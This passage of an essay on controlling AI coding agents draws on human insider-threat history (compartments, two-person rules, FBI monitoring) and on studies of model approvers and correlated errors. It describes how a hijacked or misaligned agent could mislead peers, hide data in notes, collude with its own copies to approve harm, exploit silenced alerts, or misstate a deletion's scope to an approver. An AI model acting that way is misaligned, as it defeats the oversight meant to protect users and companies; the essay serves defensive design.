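Neither account is conclusive. Szilard had openly opposed the policy during the war. Groves was defending his own rule and, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, had disliked Szilard from the start. The claim about eighteen months can't be tested, because nobody could run the project again without compartmentalization. The more moderate witnesses are more convincing. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions, because poor exchange of information was delaying solutions. Groves's own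 scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried in 1943 that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. After the war the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Secrecy between groups very probably slowed the work, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

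Groves did allow exceptions. The agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos specified what kinds of information could pass, which people could exchange it and how. For the most sensitive matters, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago in person. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings, which he thought essential for solving hard problems. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception for the top scientists, which stayed "inside the fence". The historian Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes an Oppenheimer memo on the laboratory's rules as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's approach. In terms of the repository example, Oppenheimer drew the boundary around people who needed to work together.

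Los Alamos was also where Soviet spies got their most useful information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, learned much of the technical information he gave Moscow about the bomb while working there, and the project's counterintelligence agents discovered the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. This suggests that the laboratory's openness made spying easier, although Los Alamos also held the secrets most worth stealing. Spies got information out of the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago too, so compartments didn't prevent leaks, but they probably limited how much any one spy could give away.

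### What the 9/11 Commission found

The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that US agencies had held information relevant to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that it often did not reach people who could have used it. Sometimes the information was accessible but nobody asked for it, as with National Security Agency material that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Sometimes an agency distributed it only through a restricted channel. In other cases, somebody asked for it but the rules did not allow an answer.

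The 9/11 Commission traced these failures to a flaw in need-to-know, which works only if officials can tell beforehand who will need each piece of information. An analyst can't explain why they need a clue they haven't seen. Incentives made this worse, because officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. Agencies also kept too much secret. Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) quotes the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, saying that half of the classified documents he reviewed did not need to be classified.

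The Commission still accepted that spies were a real danger, and it did not propose that everyone should see everything. It also observed that, after the attacks, officials anxious not to repeat the mistake circulated "practically every reported threat, however dubious", even to the President. Someone who receives every warning may still miss the important one. Formal rules were also not the whole cause of the earlier failure. The Attorney General, John Ashcroft, had blamed Justice Department memoranda from 1995 for the failure to share threat information in the summer of 2001. In a study, the Commission's own staff called that an erroneous oversimplification, as the Federation of American Scientists (2009) reported when the government released the study.

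The Commission's remedy was to separate a report's content from the sources and methods behind it. Agencies would write each report first in its most shareable form and let people elsewhere search for it. Anyone who needed more could request it and would get access if the network's rules allowed, and the system would record who had looked. A company could similarly give all its agents a searchable index that describes what each compartment contains without revealing the contents. An agent with a failing payments test could then discover that the currency library changed on Tuesday and ask for help, even though it can't read the library's code.

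### Fort Hood and the people who watch for insiders

On 5 November 2009, US Army Major Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas and wounded twenty-nine. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) use the case to show how an organisation can miss even very obvious warnings.

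The Army kept two sets of files on each officer. Local files were detailed, but the Army destroyed them when the officer moved to a new post. The evaluation reports that followed an officer from post to post consisted of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all of Hasan's were positive. An FBI-led counterterrorism task force in San Diego had obtained emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist, reportedly Anwar al-Awlaki. The San Diego office wanted an investigation, but the task force's Washington office had jurisdiction and gave the case a lower priority. Neither office monitored Hasan's further messages, because misunderstandings and problems with their information systems led each to believe that the other was doing so.

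Officials in Washington read only the evaluation reports and didn't look at the local files or speak to Hasan's colleagues. A junior official concluded that the emails were part of a research project and didn't pass them on to Hasan's superiors. As a result, no one who had heard Hasan's statements also knew about the emails.

Besides divided records, Bunn and Sagan blame a cumbersome process for removing officers, the incentive to keep someone with Hasan's specialty in the service, fear of appearing to discriminate against a Muslim officer, and supervisors who knew that Hasan would soon be someone else's responsibility. Some of those supervisors had enough information to act and didn't. Still, the case shows that dividing information to limit what an insider can learn can also hide warning signs from the people who watch for insiders.

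This could easily happen with agents. One copy might ask an unusual number of questions about how the login page stores passwords, while a copy in another compartment tests which outside addresses it can contact. Each might look harmless to a reviewer who sees only one compartment. The security team therefore needs records from every compartment, in a common format, and one named person responsible for following up each concern. But collecting the records in one place makes an exception to the compartments, and a thief who got in could learn about every project at once. The company can reduce this risk by removing passwords and customer data from the records before combining them, and by preventing the security team's software from changing the systems it monitors.

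### Which costs carry over to agents

Some drawbacks of compartments come from human nature and should largely disappear with agents. The company needn't worry that an agent will resign in frustration, as Condon did. A physicist who joined another group might have needed weeks to catch up, but a company can give a fresh copy of an agent the relevant documents and have it working within minutes.

But somebody still has to realise which documents are relevant, and models have been poor at this. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested groups of agents on 65 decisions in which each agent held some facts the others lacked. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. One agent knows the river is nearly as high as the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water.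 Together, these facts rule out the bridge, but the information all four share makes the wrong destinations look attractive.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents tended to agree quickly based on what they all knew. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion closed about half the gap between divided and complete information for human groups, but slightly less than a third of it for groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Larger groups of agents did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, which is discouraging for a company with many compartments.

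Newer models still have this problem. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Groups scored 43% after ordinary discussion in turns, compared with 95% for agents that had all the facts.

The agents could usually reason well enough once they had the facts. When Li and colleagues made every GPT-4.1 agent reveal everything it knew at the start, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A company can't do that without abolishing its compartments, but a much smaller exchange achieved most of the gain. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round for two rounds, and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0%. Babu and colleagues had software choose which agent should speak next and whether to ask for new evidence, clarification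 or a challenge. With their best versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 100% accuracy. Their method uses more computing because it tries out possible next steps before committing to one.

These results suggest that a company can keep its compartments and still recover many of the missed connections if it organises how agents share facts instead of relying on them to ask. The results probably overstate how easy this would be. The agents in the experiments chose from a short list of options and could share any fact, whereas agents in real compartments would have to withhold some. The experimental agents were also all trying to find the right answer. A hijacked agent could choose the one or two facts it shares to mislead the others, or hide stolen data in what it sends.

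People can also get around overly strict compartments by talking informally. Szilard remarked that significant matters gradually leaked through anyway, and some of those leaks presumably helped the work. Agents in well-enforced compartments can't informally mention a problem to a colleague, so a badly placed boundary may keep causing trouble until a person notices.

Agents offer one option that the Manhattan Project lacked. When nothing in any single compartment explains a failure, the company can start a temporary copy that may read from several compartments but can't change anything or connect to a network. The copy writes a short note for an engineer to check, and the company then deletes the copy's memory, whereas a physicist who had read both sets of papers would have remembered them. A hostile copy could still hide something in the note, and while it runs it can read more than any other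 agent in the company, so engineers would want to reserve this method for rare, puzzling failures rather than use it for the 60 handoffs a day.

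## Separation of duties: requiring a second party to approve

Separation of duties means requiring different parties to propose, approve and carry out a sensitive action. It guards against harm that narrow access and compartments don't prevent, such as an agent adding a flaw to the payments code it has to edit.

### Accounting, nuclear weapons and code review

Separation of duties comes from accounting. In a well-run office, the clerk who orders goods doesn't also confirm the delivery and pay the supplier, because a clerk who did all three could pay a cousin for goods that never arrived. When different people do these jobs, the clerk needs an accomplice in the office to commit the same fraud.

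NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes separation of duties as control AC-5. Organisations that follow it write down which duties need different people and set access to match. The control specifically bars staff who manage access from also managing the audit records, because an administrator with both jobs could grant themselves a permission, use it and delete the evidence. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), which draws on more than 3,000 insider cases, lists separation of duties, together with least privilege, among its 22 recommended practices.

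For the most dangerous actions, organisations use a stricter form called dual authorisation or two-person control, in which a command runs only after two authorised people approve it. The US Department of Energy (DOE) applies a version of this to nuclear weapons so that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive, according to its *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*. DOE's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to have technical knowledge and to be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorised step, so a guard who can't follow the work wouldn't qualify.

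Software companies commonly separate duties through code review. A colleague reads each change before it joins the product, and in many companies the system blocks the change until that colleague approves it. The DOE's condition applies here too, because a reviewer who has never worked on payments may comment on untidy code but miss that the change removes the limit on refunds.

### One deletion, from proposal to audit

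Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent to remove 4,000 test accounts from the live customer database. The agent writes a command that deletes every account created before a certain date, and submits it with a short explanation. It can't run the command itself, because it has no credential for deleting anything from the live database.

The request goes to a second engineer, who didn't assign the job and gains nothing from finishing it quickly. A separate program counts the accounts that the command would delete and shows the engineer the total, 212,000, next to the request. The agent's explanation mentions only 4,000, so an approver who relied on it would have let the command through. The engineer refuses. The agent rewrites the command to select only accounts with a "test" label, the new count is 4,000, and the engineer approves. The approval allows that exact command to run once.

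A small program, not the agent or the engineer, holds the database credential. It checks the approval, makes a backup and runs the deletion. At the end of the week, somebody from another team compares the list of approvals with the database's own record of deletions. A deletion with no matching approval means that someone bypassed the process. An approval four seconds after the request suggests that the engineer didn't read it, and others might never notice this if that engineer also kept the audit records.

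Companies can easily combine the proposing and approving roles by accident. NIST warns that violations of separation of duties may span several systems, so an organisation has to consider all its systems together. One copy of the agent might propose a change under one account while another copy approves it under a second, and the records would show two different parties. The company therefore needs to record which model is behind each account.

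Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that divides these roles and also isolates the agent. On a benchmark written by one person, the share of harmful actions that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, while the system refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

### How much a second approver adds

A second approver is useful only for catching what the first one misses. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly passes a harmful action with probability q. If their errors are unrelated, both pass it with probability q². But a change that confuses one reviewer often confuses another. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the approvers always err together. The probability that both pass the harmful action is then

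q² + r × q × (1 − q)

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a wrong approval counts as 1 and a correct refusal as 0, each approver's result has variance q(1 − q). The covariance of the two results is the probability that both are wrong, minus q². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

| Chance that one approver passes a harmful action | Both pass it, r = 0 | Both pass it, r = 0.5 | Both pass it, r = 1 |
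|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

If two approvers each miss 10% of harmful actions, a company that assumes their errors are independent expects both to miss 10 of every 1,000. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, they will both miss 55. If r is 1, they will both miss 100, as many as one approver would miss alone.

Correlation does proportionally more damage when the approvers are good. A correlation of 0.5 makes a double failure 5.5 times as likely as it would be with unrelated errors in the 10% row, and about 50 times as likely in the 1% row. If a company adds a second excellent reviewer who shares roughly half of the first one's blind spots, it will be about twice as safe, compared with a hundred times as safe if their errors were unrelated.

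The same arithmetic applies when there is only one approver, as long as the agent is honest. An agent that proposes a harmful deletion by mistake has already missed the harm, and the chance that the approver misses it too is q + r(1 − q). If the approver misses 10% of harmful actions in general (q) and r is 0.5, that chance is 55%. A reviewer who does well on a standard test can therefore miss many of a particular agent's mistakes.

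### Coercion and conspiracy among people

People can also defeat the rule deliberately. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, kidnapped both families and forced the managers to help. They got away with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted.

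The bank's two approvers could each judge independently, but the rule failed because the same threat reached both. Agents can't be coerced by kidnapping their families, but what they read can influence them, and a reviewing agent often reads the same material as the agent it reviews. An instruction planted in the notes that come with a software library may hijack both. A company that wants independent approvers has to consider what could influence both at once, as well as who they are.

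Insiders also conspire. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. They describe a 1998 attempt by a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Nuclear security experts seem to underrate the danger. In a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold such material, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

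The 10% figure shows that insiders can sometimes find partners, but it doesn't measure how often two-person rules fail. The database can't include crimes that nobody attempted because they would have needed a partner, and some of the sites may not have had such a rule. Recruiting a human colleague is still risky, because the colleague may report the plan. A misaligned model might not need to persuade its copies, because they share its weights and may share its aims. The formula for honest errors would then be far too optimistic, because a copy with the same harmful aim would approve the action nearly every time.

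NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. Rotating among copies of one model would achieve very little, so it makes more sense to rotate among people or among models from different developers.

Each additional approver is another insider. Bunn and Sagan report that, in one database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An approver should therefore be able to allow or refuse an action but not start one. With that restriction, a hijacked reviewer could still approve a bad deletion requested by someone else, but couldn't delete anything itself.

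### Copies, different models and people

The cheapest approver is another copy of the same model. Because the copies share weights, the correlation between their misses (r) is probably high. It is probably still below 1, since a model's answers vary between runs and the reviewer can have different instructions. If each copy misses 10% of harmful actions and r is between 0.5 and 1, both copies will miss between 5.5% and 10% of them.

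How the company sets up the review also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge actions such as code changes, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just taken the action. Models tended to be more lenient in the same conversation, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change. In another setting, the researchers measured how reliably the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its code in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response.

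The bias came mainly from continuing the conversation. Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning didn't consistently help. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers usually test reviewing models on fixed examples that other models or people produced, where the bias is weak or absent, so a reviewer may look better in testing than it is in use.

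A company can avoid most of this by starting every review in a new conversation, which costs almost nothing. But the copies still aren't independent. If the model never learned that a certain encryption setting is unsafe, the reviewing copy won't object to it, even in a new conversation.

A different model may have knowledge the first one lacks. Security engineers already apply this idea to ordinary software. When NIST asks for independent filters on the same data, it means filters with different code and supporting libraries, such as two image filters from different vendors. But models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with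 the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for a company that wants to pair the two best models it can buy, because correlated errors weaken good approvers the most. Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself.

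The 60% figure covers only cases where both models had already failed, so it isn't r. Forecasting gives a closer measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of each pair of models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. If errors in approving actions were correlated to the same degree, two models that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss about 8% of them, and two people with the same error rate would both miss about 3%. Approving a database command is very different from predicting an election, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

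It seems to matter a great deal which two models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested models on difficult science questions. On its measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer, one pair scored 0.465 and another 0.021. A company should therefore test the pair it plans to use on the kinds of action it wants them to approve.

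A model and a person should make the least related errors, and one large experiment supports this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs many commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to an automated approver, a separate model that judges whether to block each action.

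The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated approver blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. These counts imply that both missed 110 commands and that the correlation between their errors was about 0.09, which is close to independence.

That independence helped very little. The automated approver missed 116 commands by itself, and adding a person would have reduced that only to 110. If the testers had caught 90% of the commands, with the same correlation, the two together would have missed about 20. A second approver has to be attentive as well as different from the first.

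### Human attention as a scarce resource

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's earlier post *How we contain Claude across products* put the figure at roughly 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The experiment is better evidence, and it also shows that attention declines during a session. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

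Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that requires a person to approve every command may therefore find that much of the work is done without approval.

People seem to take more care over larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often do so because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger, but they must at least have read the plan. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission request may contain only a line of code.

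The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can read files and change those in its own workspace but can't reach the network by default. The agent can work largely without asking within those limits, and permission requests fell by 84%. Compartments and narrow permissions therefore make approval more useful, because the company needs a second party only for actions that could do damage outside the sandbox.

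Reducing the number of approval requests won't be enough, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. One response is to let software handle routine approvals and leave the rest to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to cause a bad decision. The approver performed worse when the developers gave it more of the conversation. Like the approver, the engineer with the count of 212,000 accounts had evidence that didn't come from the agent's explanations.

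In an early test, the automated approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the developers examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Approvers have to judge whether the user authorised an action as well as what the action does. A person who knows the project may find it easier than a model does to judge authorisation.

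The comparison with people calls for caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making automated approval the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The automated approver is also a Claude model, so when it reviews Claude's work, both models come from the same developer and have the similarities that Kim and colleagues found.

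Approval also causes delay and takes up reviewers' time. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening may sit idle until nine the next morning. Teams that adopted automated approval submit about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, although keener users may have adopted it first. In an emergency, delay can be worse than the risk of misuse, so stopping an agent should never need a second approval. NIST advises organisations to weigh the risk of delay before they require two approvals for actions that protect public safety, and it allows for an override that leaves an audit record. A company could let one engineer restore a failed payment system alone at night and have a colleague examine the record in the morning.

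One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reserves his attention for work that affects other people. He uses automated approval for all of his own coding, but when Claude Code reviews a colleague's change on his behalf, he goes back to manual approval and checks each review himself.

A company could test whether its approvers read requests by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous one that does nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment, and counting how many get through. Giving the same requests to its automated approver would let it estimate both q and r for the pair it relies on. It should tell staff about the tests in advance, which would be fairer to them and might make them read more carefully. If the engineers catch only one fake request in seven, as the testers did, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard until it has made the requests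 rarer or easier to judge.

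## Monitoring, and how well insider-threat programs for people have worked

Approval covers only the few actions that a company has marked as sensitive. A coding agent also runs thousands of ordinary commands that nobody approves individually, and it can do harm through those too. Monitoring has to catch whatever the other precautions miss. Governments and large companies have monitored their staff for decades, but they have little evidence about how well it works.

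### From hiring to investigation

An insider-threat program begins with vetting, before the employee has any access. Martin and Mercer list the usual checks, which cover identity, qualifications and criminal records and sometimes include psychological tests. Vetting can miss people who are already dangerous. Bunn and Sagan point out that the spy Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests. Vetting also can't detect an intention that someone forms later. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

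The US government has traditionally reinvestigated staff with security clearances from time to time. Under continuous evaluation, it can review their records at any point while they hold the clearance, so an arrest might come to light within days instead of years. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, a RAND study for the US Defense Department, that the data would be much the same as before. The main change is how often somebody looks at it.

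Activity monitoring records what people print, copy, email and download. In *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, Greitzer and Ferryman describe several ways to search such records. The simplest raises an alarm when a count passes a limit, such as 500 files copied in an hour. Some software looks for known attack patterns and nearly always misses a completely new one. Anomaly detection looks for statistically unusual behaviour, but a patient insider can increase the suspicious activity slowly until the software treats it as normal.

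Colleagues notice things that software can't, but they often keep quiet. Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and warned some fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but according to Bunn and Sagan, apparently none of those union members did. Even when colleagues know a great deal, as they did at Fort Hood, the information may not reach the investigators.

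Investigators then have to decide what each alert or report means. They are insiders too, and they know the program better than anyone. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, worked in counterintelligence. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he avoided moves within the bureau that would have required a lie detector test.

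### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a week, each a single job from start to finish, and 10 of those sessions are harmful. The base rate, or the share of sessions that are harmful, is 0.01%. The company has a good monitor, which catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 false alarms, or more than a hundred for every real case. Reviewing all of the roughly 1,009 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 252 hours, or a full working week for six people.

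If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more harmful sessions hardly changes this share. A monitor that caught all 10 would still produce about 1,010 alerts, only 1% of them real. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Total alerts | Alerts that are real | Review time |
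|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 109 | 8% | 27 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 19 | 47% | 5 hours |

The company could reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more harmful sessions. Combining different kinds of evidence usually works better. In Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), Patrick Reidy, then the FBI's chief information security officer, gives the example of employees who print unusually large amounts on a Friday afternoon. Investigating all of them would waste time, but checking the ones the organisation fired that morning might turn up something.

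At the software company, a second check might dismiss 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real alerts. That would leave about 108 alerts and 27 hours of review, and the alerts would include 8 of the 10 harmful sessions. The second check needs to use different evidence from the first, or it will tend to flag the same harmless sessions.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop responding. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They went through four fences and set off several detectors, but nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the storage building and pouring blood on it. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The middle and top rows of the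 table show the same tenfold difference.

The Y-12 protesters were outsiders, and false alarms weren't the only cause. The cameras guards would have used to see what set off an alarm had been broken for months, so checking each alarm took more effort. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. The case supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that an alarm is of little use if it is tedious to check and nearly always false.

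An insider can also exploit how an organisation handles false alarms. Bunn visited a Russian institute where two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, monitored the route to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every employee therefore knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. A software company that silences a noisy alert for one repository creates a similar gap, and an agent that can read the monitoring settings could find it.

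### The FBI's attempt to predict spies

After Hanssen's arrest in 2001, the FBI spent more than a decade developing its insider-threat program. For a time it tried to predict which employees would turn against it, but the system was "statistically worse than random" at finding bad behaviour, according to Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013).

*Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) repeated the remark, and several readers objected that a system that is reliably wrong must contain information, since one could do the opposite of what it recommends. They were right in theory, but the reversed system could still be useless to investigators. Suppose a system flags 2% of loyal employees and 1% of spies. Reversed, it would flag 98% of loyal employees and 99% of spies, which is only slightly better than chance.

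Reidy thought the early system relied too heavily on lessons from Hanssen's case. Kate Randal, the program's lead researcher, blamed bad science, much of which looked only at known offenders. If researchers find that most spies were unhappy at work, they still have to find out how many loyal employees were unhappy too.

The FBI therefore began to compare 65 espionage cases and more than 200 problem employees with everyone else who used the bureau's computers, according to Reidy's *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, a set of slides from a talk. Researchers first compared the average amount of data that people in each group moved by five routes, such as printing and USB drives, and found no significant difference. The averages were not informative because fewer than 2% of people moved more than 80% of the data. The researchers then compared each person's activity with that person's own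 past behaviour. Within 90 days, 21% of the test group had more than one unusual spike in volume, compared with 12% of everyone else.

This is a real difference but a weak basis for an investigation. Greitzer and Ferryman suggest that perhaps 0.01% to 0.05% of an organisation's people are worth investigating as possible threats. At the higher rate, an organisation of 100,000 would have 50 such people. If the FBI's percentages held there, the test would flag about 10 of the 50, along with about 12,000 other people. Someone it flagged would be 1.75 times as likely as the average employee to be one of those 50, but the chance would still be less than one in a thousand. The FBI's percentages may not apply to spies, who made up only about a quarter of the test group.

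Reidy told his audience that detection based on behaviour was far more effective than prediction. Neither the news report nor the slides give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for either system, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was. He warned in his slides that predicting events this rare may be impossible, and advised organisations to put deterrence first. The FBI added what he called "rumble strips", reminders that policies exist and that the bureau watches how people use data. It also trained employees to avoid careless mistakes, which had caused 24% of incidents and taken up 35% of the team's time. Incidents fell by 7% in a year, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the training was the reason.

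### What thirty saboteurs had in common

*The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) covers 30 people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Before the attack, 97% of them had drawn the attention of supervisors or co-workers for worrying behaviour. Bunn and Sagan quote the figure to show that organisations ignore warnings. It is also encouraging, because it seems to suggest that employers who paid attention could stop nearly all such attacks.

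The 30 cases came from a set of 49 that *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) collected from news reports, court databases and US Secret Service files. In one case, a defence manufacturer reduced the role of a system administrator who had built its network. He moved the company's production software onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing co-workers, a program he had already planted deleted the last copy of the software. The damage exceeded $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs.

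Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be typical. Employers often don't report sabotage, because the damage is too small to prosecute, they lack evidence or they fear bad publicity. Moore and colleagues then chose 30 of the 49 cases because those files contained more of the information the analysis needed. A case in which somebody noticed the culprit's behaviour probably has a fuller file and is probably easier to solve. Colleagues may also remember odd behaviour differently after a crime. Moore and colleagues say that such comparisons can't support confident conclusions about other cases.

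The larger problem is that the researchers had no comparison group of employees who didn't commit sabotage. Their list of worrying behaviour includes drug use and violence, but also lateness, mood swings, poor hygiene and breaking the dress code. Suppose a company of 100,000 employees has 10 future saboteurs, and a fifth of all employees attract attention for something on this list. Even if all 10 saboteurs were among those 20,000 people, only one in 2,000 of them would be a saboteur.

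All 30 saboteurs had failed to get something they expected, such as a promotion or a bonus, and Moore and colleagues treat disgruntlement as central. But when the FBI compared bad insiders with presumably good ones, it found disgruntlement and workplace problems less useful as signs than it had expected. Stress from a divorce, an inability to work in a team and a habit of retaliating were better signs. Both findings may be right, because spies and saboteurs are different people, and a program designed to catch one may easily miss the other. About 90% of the 49 saboteurs received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, whereas Reidy found that only 1.5% of the espionage cases he reviewed involved administrator privileges.

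Employers can use some of the sabotage findings without predicting who will attack. Of the 49 saboteurs, 59% were former employees when they attacked, and 57% no longer had permission to use the system. Among the 30, three-quarters had created or used a way in that management didn't know about. An employer could make many of these attacks harder by reliably closing all of a person's accounts when they leave and looking for accounts that nobody can explain.

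### The insiders nobody caught

Studies of caught insiders leave out people the program deterred and people whose crimes went unnoticed. A program that catches five thieves a year might be missing one more or a hundred more. If it catches only two the next year, their case files won't show whether deterrence improved or detection got worse.

This also makes it hard to judge vetting. Reidy reports that only about 5% of the 65 spies had joined the organisation with bad intentions. Vetting may therefore be unimportant, because most people who betray an employer develop bad intentions after they join. Or it may work very well, by turning away most applicants with bad intentions, who then don't appear in the data.

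Researchers could test an insider-threat program by introducing it at randomly chosen sites and comparing losses there with losses at the rest, but the trial would have to be enormous because the events are so rare. Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that if 0.01% of people are potential threats, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Two groups of 50,000 would have about five each. If a program halved the number in one group, researchers would be comparing two or three cases with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

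Greitzer and Ferryman add that nobody can calculate what share of malicious insiders a tool catches, because the number in a working organisation is unknown. Prediction makes a tool's success even harder to measure. If a manager talks to an employee the software has flagged and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the talk prevented one or the employee was never a threat.

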